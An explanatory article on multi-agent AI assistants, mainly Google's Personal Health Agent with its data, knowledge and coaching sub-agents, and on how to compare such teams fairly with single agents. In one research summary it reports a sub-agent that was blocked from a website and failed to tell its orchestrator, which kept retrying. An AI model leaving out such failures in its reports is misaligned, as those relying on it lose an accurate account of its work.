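# Multi-agent designs for AI assistants: specialised sub-agents for data analysis, domain knowledge and coaching

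## Why an assistant might be divided into several agents

A multi-agent AI assistant divides the work of answering a user among several agents, each running on a language model with its own instructions and tools. Builders of assistants for customer service, research, software and health care can choose between this design and a single agent that does everything. For example, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu et al., 2025) describes a Google research prototype in which data analyst, health expert and coach agents serve the user in one conversation. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether dividing the work produces better answers than using a single agent.

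### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To produce each token, the model uses its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or data the surrounding program has added. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

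On its own a model only writes text. A tool call lets it do more. The model writes a request in a set format, say a few lines of Python code or a search query, and the surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a language model run in a loop of this sort: it reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as a rule for updating the history h:

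h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

At each step the program adds the latest action and its observed result to the history, and it shortens the history when it no longer fits in the model's context window. A single-agent system keeps one continuous history, however many times the program calls the model. By Kim and colleagues' definition, an agent that stops to criticise its own draft is still one agent, because the criticism takes place inside the same loop.

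A multi-agent system has two or more such loops that pass messages to each other. Often one is an orchestrator, which interprets the request, assigns parts of it to sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools and context.

### One request, two designs

Heydari and colleagues use this request as an example: "How can I improve my sleep based on last week's data?"

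The single agent used for comparison has a Python interpreter, a search engine and a function for returning the final answer. Its context starts with instructions, worked examples and a description of the user's data, including a table with one row per day and columns such as bedtime, waking time, minutes of deep sleep and resting heart rate. Given the sleep request, such an agent would write code to pull out the last seven rows, then read the output. If the bedtimes varied a lot, it might search for guidance on irregular sleep. Then it would write its advice, with the code output, the search results and the user's earlier remarks all still in its context.

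In the divided system, the orchestrator first compares the request with a list of question types. This one asks for advice based on personal data, so the coach becomes the main agent and the data agent supports it. A broader question, such as which areas of the user's health need improvement, would also involve the health expert, whose findings would go to the coach along with the data agent's. The orchestrator then rewrites the user's question as a separate question for each agent. The data agent plans an analysis, writes code, fixes the code if it fails and returns its findings as text. The coach drafts a reply. Before the user sees it, a further prompt has the model check whether the data could answer anything in the draft, such as a question about when the user goes to bed. If so, the data agent gets a follow-up question.

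In this design, each agent works from different text. The data agent gets the tables, the plan and the error messages, while the coach gets a short passage of findings. The prompt for reviewing the draft contains the user's question, the findings and the draft, but not the code or tables behind the findings.

Suppose the watch recorded only five of the seven nights, and the user mentioned ten messages ago that she is working night shifts. The single agent would have both facts in its context, though it might not use them. In a team, the orchestrator may leave the night shifts out of its question to the data agent, and the data agent may report an average without mentioning that two nights are missing. The coach could then give confident advice that treats her work schedule as a bad habit.

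Tests have found that information can be lost in both directions between an orchestrator and its sub-agents. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators gave fact-finding questions to sub-agents with web search and saw only their final answers. One orchestrator needed the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but told its sub-agent to look for a film. Another asked for growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated readers kept the sub-agent out, but the sub-agent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A third rejected a sub-agent's date of 2016 for a novel in favour of 2022, which it recalled from training.

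*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures how often an orchestrator fails to pass on information that a sub-agent needs. Its orchestrator sends work to a coding sub-agent through two free-text fields, and every call starts a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never sent it to the sub-agent. This omission was most common in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest. The true rate of omission is probably higher, because if a detail arrived after the sub-agent had written the code, the paper counted the error as the sub-agent's.

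Sending a sub-agent the whole context is a poor way to avoid losses at handoff. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared sub-agents that received only a task instruction, the orchestrator's whole context, or a selection made by the orchestrator. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the selection scored best, because the bare instruction left out clues from earlier steps and the whole context included too much irrelevant material. The sample is small, but the result fits the other evidence. The way the sender writes the message also matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss at handoff for all six models it tested, and traced most of it to summaries made from earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that part of the loss.

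### Five architectures

An orchestrator with sub-agents is one of five arrangements that Kim and colleagues distinguish. The arrangements differ in whether there is an orchestrator and whether the agents can message one another. The last column below gives rough counts of model calls, calculated from their formulas, for three agents that take five steps each, with two rounds of coordination or debate and, in the hybrid, one round of exchange between sub-agents.

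| Architecture | Message flow | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single | No messages; one agent keeps everything in one context | 5 |
| Independent | Each agent sends its result to an aggregator, and none hears from the others | 16 |
| Centralised | The orchestrator sends tasks to the sub-agents, and they reply only to it | 32 |
| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other until they settle on an answer | 31 |
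| Hybrid | The orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also message one another to a limited extent | 33 |

Google's health prototype is centralised. In an independent version, all three specialists would answer the user's full sleep question at the same time and an aggregator would join the answers, so the coach would write its advice before the data agent had found anything. In a decentralised version, the three would debate the answer with no agent assigning work. Real systems often fall in between. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats centralised and decentralised as the ends of a range, defined by how much of the planning, assignment, review and combining one controller does.

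### The reasons for dividing

The most common reason to divide an assistant is to keep each agent focused. An agent with many tools has to choose among them at every step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Building multi-agent systems* that agents often start to struggle at 20 or more tools, while *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at 8 to 12. Instructions can also conflict. A support agent should be patient and a code reviewer critical, and an agent instructed to be both may not reliably be either. Xu and Heydari (2025), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, similarly argue that working out a month's average sleep takes different skills from advising someone on how to sleep better. The number of tools can hardly be the problem for the sleep request, since the single agent had only three, so the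 case for dividing the work there has to rest on instructions. Even an agent with many tools can now search for the one it needs and load only that tool's description, which by Anthropic's figures cuts token use by up to 85%.

Separate contexts can help because models tend to do worse as their contexts fill up, particularly with material irrelevant to the current step. In Anthropic's example, a support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a fault, which adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to its context. A sub-agent could do the lookup and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that the diagnosis needs. The data agent in the sleep example suits a separate context well because it works through tables, code and error messages and hands over a few findings. The coach and the health expert suit separate contexts less well because they need much of the same information about the user. Anthropic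 advises builders to divide work by the context that each part needs and warns against dividing it by type of work. When it divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

Sub-agents can also run at the same time, which helps when the parts of a task are independent, such as researching Asian and European markets separately. Anthropic describes the benefit as wider coverage more than speed. The sleep request would benefit little from running them in parallel, because the coaching agent has to wait for the data.

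Dividing an assistant also allows one agent to check another's work. The second agent can test the work against stated criteria without knowing how the first produced it, so the two need to share very little context. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. Verifiers also tend to approve work after only one or two passing tests.

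Finally, a team can build, test and audit the parts separately. Heydari and colleagues evaluated each sub-agent alone before joining them, and they argue that tracing an output back to the agent responsible makes the system easier to explain, which matters in health. Renney and colleagues add that agents not needed for a request stay idle and cost nothing, and that smaller, cheaper models can take over narrow roles. These features help engineers, but testing each part alone does not check the messages between the parts, where the information about night shifts was lost.

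### The costs

Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from copying material into several contexts, sending messages to coordinate the work, and writing summaries for each handoff. Users also wait longer. The Google prototype made 6.5 model calls per turn of conversation and took 205 seconds, compared with 3.0 calls and 36 seconds for the single agent.

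An orchestrator is also a bottleneck for information. When one sub-agent finds something that another needs, the orchestrator has to notice this and pass it on, and details get lost along the way. Anthropic describes an alternative in which agents read and write a shared store directly. This removes the bottleneck, but agents can keep responding to each other's entries and use up tokens without converging. A divided system also needs more upkeep because each agent has its own instructions to maintain, and the orchestrator can send a request to the wrong agent.

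### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison between a team of agents and a single agent can show the effect of dividing the work only if both have the same base model, tools and budget, and instructions of the same quality. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons often changed several of these at once, which leaves no way to tell what caused any difference in results.

Budget is the condition that experimenters break most easily. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls, and a single agent that answers once makes one. A single agent also improves with more calls, for example if it answers five times and the program takes the majority answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the apparent gain accordingly:

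team − one quick answer = (team − best single agent on the team's budget) + (best single agent on the team's budget − one quick answer)

Only the first bracket measures coordination. He applies the split to figures that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark. One run of a single agent scored 67.0%, and a two-round debate among five agents scored 71.5%. A simple majority vote over the five debaters' first-round answers scored 74.7%, so the debate used more compute and scored about three points lower than a vote taken before it began.

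The debate also cost more than its ten calls suggest, because in the second round each agent reads what the others wrote. For K agents, T rounds and a share r of each call's tokens that goes to the answer, *PACE* gives the number of single answers that the same tokens would buy:

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

With five agents, two rounds, and prompts as long as answers (r = ½), k comes to 20.

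Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: tokens, thinking tokens (text that a model generates to reason before it answers), money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Nobody can match a team and a single agent on all six at once, so he proposes a separate test for each conclusion. To show that coordination helps, a team must outperform a single agent that used at least as much of the chosen resources. A gain is ruled out if a single agent did at least as well as the team while using no more of them.

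In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, a single agent and teams of agents ran on the same model with the same search tool. For a question with n items, the single agent could make up to 2n searches. A team's orchestrator could make up to 2n calls to sub-agents, with two searches allowed per call, so the team could search twice as many times. The single agent still did better on facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, getting 75% right on average, against 66% for orchestrators that had to delegate every item.

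Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found the reported counts of thinking tokens unreliable. When they raised the thinking budget for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 100 tokens to 10,000, a single agent's visible text only grew from 138 words to 275. They therefore compared systems with the same requested budget, which they defend as the fairest method available.

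In a comparison between one agent and several, instructions are the hardest condition to keep the same, because the point of dividing an assistant is to give each agent different instructions. The closest an experimenter can get is to give the single agent all the information the specialists have and put as much effort into its prompt as into theirs. Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that a better prompt for a single agent worked as well.

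## Google's Personal Health Agent: three sub-agents and the test of each

Google's Personal Health Agent has three sub-agents, which are a data agent, a coach, and a knowledge agent (the health expert in the sleep example). Heydari and colleagues tested each one alone before joining them under an orchestrator, usually comparing it with a Gemini model that had a short prompt and no tools. The sub-agents did better on most of the tests, sometimes by a wide margin. But their instructions and tools differed so much from those of the models they were compared with that the results are weak evidence on whether three agents are better than one.

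### From users' questions to three roles

The researchers started by collecting 1,370 health queries from Google Search, the Gemini chatbot, the Fitbit community forum and Insights Explorer, an experimental chatbot in the Fitbit app that answered questions about the wearer's own data. They also surveyed 555 Insights Explorer users about what they wanted from it and where it fell short. In a one-hour workshop, 14 specialists in user experience, product, engineering and research grouped the material by what users were trying to achieve. Two researchers then coded a sample of the queries independently, agreed on a set of categories and sorted the rest. The analysis produced four kinds of need.

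| Kind of need | Example | Sub-agents assigned |
|---|---|---|
| General health knowledge | "How long is strep contagious?" | Knowledge |
| Insight into personal data | "What is my current fitness level?" | Data, knowledge |
| Wellness advice | "How do I improve my deep sleep?" | Data, coach |
| Personal symptoms | "How can I tell if I have high blood pressure?" | Knowledge |

Three sub-agents cover the four kinds of need because the knowledge agent handles both general knowledge and symptoms. The team also listed 26 common types of question and specified which sub-agents should handle each. A question about the user's longest sleep last month goes only to the data agent, since it just needs a calculation. A request for an eight-week running plan during pregnancy goes to all three. The orchestrator used this list in the sleep example.

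The needs study is good evidence that people want different things from a health assistant, and that a single question can require arithmetic, medical knowledge and advice at once. It does not show how many agents should provide them. To justify dividing the work among sub-agents, Heydari and colleagues rely on two analogies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that the mind contains specialised subsystems that work largely independently, and the researchers treat each sub-agent as such a module. They also point to health care, where professionals with different training achieve more together than any could alone.

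Neither analogy, to Fodor's modules or to human care teams, fits the sub-agents easily. Fodor's modules were mainly for perception and language. He thought general reasoning was not modular because it can draw on anything a person knows, and advising someone on their sleep looks more like general reasoning than vision. Care teams exist because nobody has time to train as a dietitian, a cardiologist and a statistician. But the three sub-agents all run on Gemini models, and a Gemini model has the same training whichever role its prompt describes.

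### The WEAR-ME volunteers

Much of the health data in the tests comes from WEAR-ME, a Google study originally run to test whether a smartwatch and ordinary blood tests could reveal insulin resistance, a condition that often precedes type 2 diabetes. In *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers*, Metwally, Heydari and colleagues (2025) report enrolling 4,416 US residents aged 21 to 80 who wore a Fitbit or a Google Pixel Watch. Participants shared their watch data, filled in questionnaires about their health and habits, and had a fasting blood sample taken at a Quest Diagnostics centre within 65 days.

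Only 1,165 of them, about a quarter, supplied complete data, including at least 14 days of watch records. Their median age was 45 and their median body mass index (BMI) was 28, in the overweight range. About 78% described themselves as white. They included 246 people with high blood pressure and 64 with diabetes. Since the study dropped everyone with incomplete records, its data are probably more complete than a typical watch wearer's, and a health assistant would regularly have to handle gaps.

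With the help of clinicians, Heydari and colleagues identified the ten most common health profiles in this group and drew five people at random from each. Four profiles have no chronic disease: someone training for a sport, a healthy person with one thing to improve, a sedentary person, and someone recovering from an injury or a disruptive life event. The other six each centre on a chronic condition, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or anxiety and depression. Primary care physicians then wrote a fictional but plausible life story and a goal for each of the 50 people, to go with their real measurements. One persona is a 54-year-old woman with diabetes and depression who has been inactive since a frightening hospital stay and wants to get her BMI below 30 and walk 10,000 steps a day.

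### The data agent: a written plan, then code

The data agent answers questions using three tables. The first is the daily table from the sleep example, which also records steps and active minutes. The second has one row per workout. The third gives the range of values in the wider population by age and sex.

The agent works in two stages, so that the model decides what to calculate before it works out how to program it. In the first stage, the model receives the question, a description of every column and some summary statistics, and writes an analysis plan in plain language. The prompt forbids code here. The plan must define each vague word in terms of specific columns and be exact enough that another analyst following it would get the same numbers. In the second stage, the model turns the plan into Python code, which the surrounding program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where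 faulty code can do no harm. If the code fails, the model gets the question, the plan and the error message, and tries again.

Heydari and colleagues give "Am I getting more fit recently?" as an example of the vague questions that the data agent has to handle. None of the three tables has a column for fitness, so the plan must first choose something to stand in for it. A plan that follows the agent's instructions could run like this:

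1. Treat "fit" as a lower resting heart rate and more active zone minutes, which are minutes of activity that raise the heart rate. Treat "getting more" as a change between two periods.
2. Take the last 180 days and split them into two halves of 90 days.
3. Count the days in each half that have a value in both columns. If either half has fewer than 30, stop and report that the data are insufficient.
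4. Calculate the average of each measure for each half.
5. Check whether the daily values follow a bell curve. If they do, compare the halves with a t-test. If not, use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and does not need a bell curve.
6. Return the averages, the number of days and the test results, without interpretation.

Another analyst might reasonably have chosen other measures or a full year. The agent only has to give one sensible reading of the question, and the user can then ask for another. In one published conversation, for example, a user asked whether their daily step count had changed in the past year, and the agent compared the first half of the year with the second. It found averages of 8,037 and 8,112 steps and reported no significant change.

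These plans have a weakness that the evaluation did not measure. A t-test treats each day as independent evidence, but resting heart rate is similar from one day to the next, and a cold can raise it for a week. The t-test will therefore make a chance difference between two periods look more convincing than it is.

#### How good were the plans?

To grade plans, Heydari and colleagues worked with data scientists on a checklist that covers the choice of timeframe, the handling of columns, checks for missing data, the statistics, and whether the plan answers what the user meant to ask. Ten data scientists then spent 47 hours applying it to 141 plans by various models. This was too slow to repeat for every experiment, so the researchers used the ratings to develop an autorater on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On plans held back for testing, the autorater agreed with an individual expert on 82.4% of checklist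 items, about as often as the experts agreed with one another (82.2%). For total scores, the intraclass correlation between the autorater and the experts was 0.838, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The autorater then graded plans for 99 health questions by the data agent and by plain Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Part of the score | Points available | Plain Gemini | Data agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeframe | 2 | 70.7% | 96.0% |
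| Data transformations | 4 | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Data availability | 5 | 5.3% | 66.5% |
| Statistical tests | 6 | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Match with the user's intent | 1 | 71.7% | 85.9% |
| Total | 18 | 53.7% | 75.6% |

About three-quarters of the gap between the data agent's total and plain Gemini's comes from the data availability row, which covers whether the plan checks for enough usable days before it draws a conclusion. The data agent earned 3.3 of the 5 points there, and plain Gemini earned 0.3. On the remaining 13 points, the data agent scored about 79% and plain Gemini about 72%. The two were level on statistical tests.

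The prompts explain much of this. Plain Gemini's prompt consisted of two sentences, a note on the output format and the user's question. It did not describe the tables, so the model had to guess which columns existed. The data agent's prompt was several hundred words long and described the tables. It also required the plan to set a minimum number of data points, state what happens when there are too few, and check important columns for missing values. The checklist then gave points for these same things. The comparison does show that a model rarely checks for missing data unless its instructions mention it, but a single agent with the same instructions might check just as often.

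The autorater's high agreement with the experts also needs a qualification, because the researchers dropped 7 of the original 33 checklist items that the experts disagreed on or rarely needed. Some of the dropped items covered whether a plan considered how the data were distributed before calculating averages. In their discussion, the researchers name neglect of distributions as one of the data agent's main weaknesses, so the final checklist is lenient on a known problem.

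#### How good was the code?

For the second stage, seven data scientists took 25 highly rated plans and rewrote each as a precise description of a Python function. They also wrote 173 unit tests, which are small programs that run the function on made-up data and check the result. One group of tests covers a user who asks how active they are after sleeping less than four hours. In one test, the function receives only five days of data and should report that this is not enough. In another, the data do not follow a bell curve, and the function should choose the Mann–Whitney test.

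The data agent's code passed 75.5% of the tests at the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for plain Gemini. With up to five attempts, it reached 79.0%, so the repair loop helped only a little. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in data handling, where errors affected 25.4% of plain Gemini's tests and 11.0% of the data agent's. Errors in logic, general programming and output format were also somewhat rarer, but these differences could be due to chance.

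The two prompts were more alike here because both included the column descriptions. The data agent also received a summary of the user's data and a warning that the date is the row label, not an ordinary column. Overlooking this is a common cause of failure in such code, so the warning may account for part of the fall in data handling errors.

Neither test measured whether planning first works better than writing code straight from the user's question. Both systems wrote code from the same finished descriptions, which human experts had prepared from good plans. The researchers also did not test the whole path from a vague question to a final number, and even a correct program gives a misleading answer if its plan used the wrong measure.

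### The knowledge agent: search, then answer

The knowledge agent answers medical questions in a loop that Heydari and colleagues call reason, investigate and examine. It first breaks the question into points it can check. Then it chooses a tool, looks up one point, reads the result and decides whether to look further. Its tools are a web search, the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (a large collection of medical literature), Data Commons (a Google service with population statistics) and a Python sandbox.

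In one of the published conversations, a 19-year-old asks whether to worry about an HbA1c result of 6.2%. HbA1c is a blood measure of average sugar levels over the past few months. The agent's reply cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which defines prediabetes as 5.7% to 6.4%. It also mentions the BMI of 27 and average of only five active minutes a day in the user's records, and advises seeing a doctor. Without the search tool, a model might well give the same range from memory, but it could not show the user where the figure came from.

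#### Exams and diagnoses

The first test used 2,145 multiple-choice questions from practice exams in endocrinology, cardiology, sleep medicine and fitness coaching. The knowledge agent got 83.6% right and plain Gemini 2.0 Pro got 81.8%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about 39 questions. Only fitness showed a significant gain by itself (89.7% against 86.2%). In cardiology, the scores were 73.7% and 73.2%. Exam questions mostly test what the model learned in training, and a search tool seems to add little to that.

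In the second test, the researchers surveyed 2,000 people who had recently had symptoms such as back pain, dizziness or a cough, and kept 1,511 usable cases. Each respondent described the symptoms in their own words and reported the diagnosis they eventually received. The knowledge agent listed the ten most likely diagnoses for each case. Its first choice was correct in 46.1% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was in its top ten in 84.5%.

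The baseline in this test was another agent, a diagnostic system from earlier work at Google that the researchers rebuilt on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Its first choice was correct in 41.4% of cases, and its top ten diagnoses included the correct one in about 81%. This comparison is fairer than the others because both agents had instructions written for diagnosis. The margin was a modest 4.7 points, and it measures a difference between two single agents.

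There are two further reasons for caution about the diagnosis figures. First, the researchers describe the task as conversational, but each system received the whole description of the symptoms at once and asked no questions, although a good follow-up question often distinguishes one diagnosis from another. Second, another Gemini model, 2.5 Pro, judged whether each listed diagnosis matched the respondent's. The researchers checked their data-plan autorater carefully against human experts, but they report no such check for the diagnosis autorater.

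#### What users meant by "trustworthy"

For the third test, the researchers wrote 50 health questions that included personal details such as age, ethnicity or an existing disease. Seventeen ordinary users compared the answers without knowing which system had written them. The knowledge agent scored 96.9% on "trustworthiness", and plain Gemini scored 38.7%.

The label is broader than the question behind it. Raters were told to click the links in each answer and judge whether any statistics came from the cited sources. Plain Gemini had no search tool, so it produced references from memory, and many of these presumably led nowhere or did not contain the figure. The knowledge agent copied its links from search results. The result shows that a system with web access cites sources properly and a system without it does not. An answer with a broken link can still be medically correct, and the test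 did not measure medical correctness.

On two other questions, plain Gemini did as well or slightly better. Raters found that 98.1% of its answers addressed the question, against 97.6% for the knowledge agent. They found that 98.6% of its answers were grounded in the user's personal details, against 95.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. But in side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred the knowledge agent's personalisation 71.9% of the time. Plain Gemini apparently mentioned the user's circumstances at least as reliably but made less use of them.

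#### The clinicians' ratings

The most demanding test used real records from 30 of the WEAR-ME participants. For each person, the knowledge agent and plain Gemini each wrote a health summary from the questionnaire, the blood results and 90-day averages of the watch data. Five physicians spent 77 hours comparing the summaries side by side, again without knowing which system had written which. The table shows how often they answered yes to each question.

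| Question about the summary | Plain Gemini | Knowledge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it highlight the most significant findings and risks? | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Does it connect different kinds of data? | 50.0% | 79.4% |
| Is it clear and comprehensive, with terms explained? | 64.2% | 96.4% |
| Are its sources relevant and accessible? | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| Are its suggested next steps justified? | 86.0% | 87.3% |
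| Is all of its information accurate? | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Do its diagnoses match the patient's record? | 93.3% | 92.1% |

The physicians found the knowledge agent's summaries more comprehensive than plain Gemini's in 93.3% of comparisons. They rated 65% of the agent's summaries useful to read before seeing a doctor, compared with 30% of Gemini's.

Better instructions and a search tool made the knowledge agent's summaries more complete and easier to check, but no more accurate. All of the significant gains are in the first four rows, which match instructions in the agent's prompt to cover the most important concerns, connect wearable data with blood tests, define every medical term and list the links it used. Plain Gemini's prompt was a short paragraph that described the model as a health specialist and told it to think step by step. The two systems did not differ significantly on the last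 three rows, which concern whether the content is right. For both systems, physicians found something wrong in the summary in about a quarter of the ratings.

Heydari and colleagues also report that the knowledge agent's reasoning was incomplete in 8.5% of interactions, where it gave either no definite conclusion or too little evidence for one. Web searches sometimes returned conflicting information, and the agent had no reliable way to choose the better source. The researchers suggest limiting the search tool to trusted health sites.

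### The coach: when to ask and when to advise

A coach has to help people do things they already half know they should do. The coaching agent draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back and helps clients work through mixed feelings about changing. Clients find their own reasons for change and have a large say in the plan.

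To adapt this for a chatbot, the researchers interviewed 11 professional coaches in sleep, fitness and life coaching. The coaches said that clients feel dismissed if they get advice too early and lose patience if the questions go on too long. In pilot tests, Gemini made both mistakes when a single prompt contained all the coaching rules. In some conversations it gave advice before it knew enough about the user, and in others it kept asking questions and never gave any.

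Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, who developed the coaching designs, explain in *Substance over Style* (2025) why one prompt struggles. At every turn, the model has to decide whether to ask, advise or finish while also composing a reply, and it is hard to specify all these decisions in one set of instructions. They therefore moved the decisions into separate model calls. After each user message, a recommendation module reads the conversation and returns yes or no. It should return yes only if the coach knows why the user wants to reach the goal, what reaching it would mean to them, what constraints they have, and what kinds of action they prefer. If the answer is yes, a second call writes the advice and invites a response. A conclusion module decides in the same way whether the conversation has reached a natural end and, if it has, writes a short summary and some encouragement.

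In one published conversation, a user who feels overwhelmed by social media asks how to set healthier limits. The coach asks what exactly is overwhelming, and learns that the user works as a DJ, needs the apps to promote shows, and keeps overrunning a one-hour limit. When the user asks how much time is normal, the coach asks how much the work requires instead of giving a figure. The coach puts together a plan only after the user settles on two hours. The plan includes writing down a purpose before opening an app and scheduling time for hobbies.

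Under Kim and colleagues' definition, this coach is still a single agent, because its modules divide up decisions but all work from the same conversation. Any benefit from the modules is evidence that better control of a conversation helps, and a single-agent assistant could have that control too.

#### Users and professional coaches as judges

Thirty-one people talked to the coach and to a baseline prompted to be a helpful, concise health assistant. Each participant chose a problem from their own life, such as poor sleep or too much screen time, and discussed it with every system in a random order. They then rated each conversation and ranked the systems. Heydari and colleagues found that participants rated the coach higher on conversation flow (75.5% against 64.5%) and on exploring their reasons for change (65.8% against 57.1%).

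The rankings were less decisive. More users preferred the coach on five of the six coaching skills, but the result was statistically significant only for active listening, where 71.0% preferred it. The two were about level on encouragement and confidence. The coach's conversations ended naturally 83.9% of the time and the baseline's 74.2%, a difference of only three conversations (26 against 23).

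Users rated the baseline higher than the coach on progress measurement, 61.3% to 48.7%. This measure covers setting a timeline and clear criteria for success. The coach spent much of the conversation on the user's goals and circumstances, while the baseline went straight to advice and had more room for targets and dates. Someone who wants a running plan may well care more about targets and dates. The researchers rewrote the coach's instructions to put more weight on progress before adding the coach to the full system, but did not repeat the separate test.

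Three professional coaches then read the transcripts without knowing which system was which. They favoured the coach by about 10 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the users. They preferred it on all six coaching skills, in 64.5% to 72.0% of comparisons, but like the users they rated the baseline higher on progress measurement. When they compared the quality of the recommendations, the coach won only 53.8% of the time, which is no better than chance, so its advantage lay in how it conducted the conversation.

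The three professionals had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the coach's design, so they judged the transcripts by standards they had helped write into its prompt. Their ratings may still be right, but this might explain why they saw a larger difference than the users did.

#### Five ways to build a coach

Srinivas and colleagues report on all five systems that users in this study talked to. Apart from the baseline, the designs combine one of two coaching prompts with different modules. With the base prompt, the model is instructed to ask questions before it advises. The expert prompt adds the professional coaches' methods, including questions about motivation and constraints. The "facilitative" designs use the recommendation and conclusion modules described above. The "interrogative" designs replace the conclusion module with a probing module that checks for reasons to ask a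 further question. The "directive" baseline has one short prompt and no modules. The win rates in the table are the share of users who ranked a design first or second out of five.

| Design | Win rate overall | Average win rate on substance | Average win rate on style | Conversations that users cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt, facilitative | 61% | 66% | 44% | 16–19% |
| Base prompt, facilitative | 58% | 52% | 57% | 16–19% |
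| Directive | 42% | 44% | 45% | 26% |
| Base prompt, interrogative | 35% | 32% | 39% | 58% |
| Expert prompt, interrogative | 3% | 7% | 14% | 71% |

"Substance" includes understanding the user's goal and giving relevant recommendations, and "style" covers length, tone and empathy. The coach that Heydari and colleagues tested matches the design in the top row.

The best and worst coach designs used the same expert prompt and differed only in their modules. The version with the probing module kept asking questions until most users gave up, while the version with the conclusion module became the favourite. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation in the tests of the three sub-agents, and it shows that the rules for when to stop asking questions matter a great deal.

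None of the five designs used the expert prompt without any modules, which would have been the most informative comparison. The claim that a model with one prompt cannot time its advice well therefore rests on the researchers' observations in the pilots. Those pilots used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a more capable model might manage with one prompt.

The study also casts some doubt on whether motivational interviewing appeals to users. In a statistical model of user satisfaction, an engaging personality and a good response to feedback had the strongest positive associations, while helping users explore the motivation behind their goal was associated with lower satisfaction. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the unpopular interrogative expert, which asked about motivation a lot. They may be right, but experience with chatbots mattered too. Of the 24 users with at least moderate experience,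 29% liked the directive design best, compared with none of the seven less experienced users. The sample was small, and all but one of the participants were under 45.

The researchers also had an autorater, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the 155 conversations on the same 19 questions that the users had answered. Its intraclass correlation with the users was between 0.16 and 0.26 on usability, the working relationship and motivational interviewing, and 0.41 on goal setting. The professional coaches agreed with the users better, with correlations of about 0.5, on all of these except motivational interviewing, where they did no better. The data-plan autorater had reached 0.838 against its experts. The difference is probably due to the task, since any careful reader can tell from the text whether a plan checks for missing values, but only the user knows how a conversation felt. An autorater would therefore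 be a poor substitute for users in any test of a coach, even if it is good enough for grading plans.

### What a test of the division would need

An experiment to test whether dividing the work helps would compare three sub-agents and an orchestrator with a single agent given all the same material: the table descriptions and planning rules, the search tools, the instructions for medical summaries, and the coaching prompt with its checks on timing. The separate tests instead compared each sub-agent with a system that lacked most of what its role requires, except in the diagnosis test, where the other system was a specialist of the same kind.

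The separate tests also left out communication between the agents. The knowledge agent's prompt describes the other two agents and suggests passing complex calculations to the data agent, but the tests included no data agent. The researchers gave the knowledge agent ready-made averages. The coach worked without any watch data, since participants were instructed not to share their health records. Nobody tested whether the coach could make good use of the data agent's findings until all three were working together.

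The best argument for separate agents is that some requirements in their prompts conflict. The knowledge agent must be comprehensive and end a summary with steps for the user to take, while the coach must keep its replies short and hold back advice until it understands the user. A single prompt with both sets of rules would have to state which applies at each point, and the pilots suggest that Gemini 1.5 Pro handled such choices badly. Separate agents solve this problem, but a single agent that loads only the instructions it needs for the current step might too. Heydari and colleagues also tested a single agent with its own tools when they later evaluated the full system.

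## Google's Personal Health Agent: the whole system against a single agent

Heydari and colleagues compared the full Personal Health Agent with a single agent and with a simpler team made of the same three specialists. In their 2025 preprint, readers judged written conversations between each system and a model playing the user. The version *Nature* published in October 2026 added a study in which 45 people talked to the systems themselves. Every group of judges ranked the full system first more often than either alternative. The results are good evidence that three specialists do better when they pass findings to one another than when they answer separately, but much weaker evidence that three agents are better than one, because the single agent was not given the coaching instructions that the team had.

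### How the orchestrator runs a conversation

The researchers designed the orchestrator around four principles:

- **Cover the full range of needs.** The system should handle everything that came up in the user research, which they doubt a single agent can do.
- **Adapt to the question.** Different questions need different agents, so the researchers rejected designs in which every agent votes or debates each time.
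- **Keep the burden on users low.** The system should never ask users for something that their own data could show.
- **Stay simple.** Extra layers of agents add waiting time and upkeep.

The low-burden principle shapes the design more than any other. A coach working alone would have to ask users how long they slept last week, so it needs the data agent's findings before it replies.

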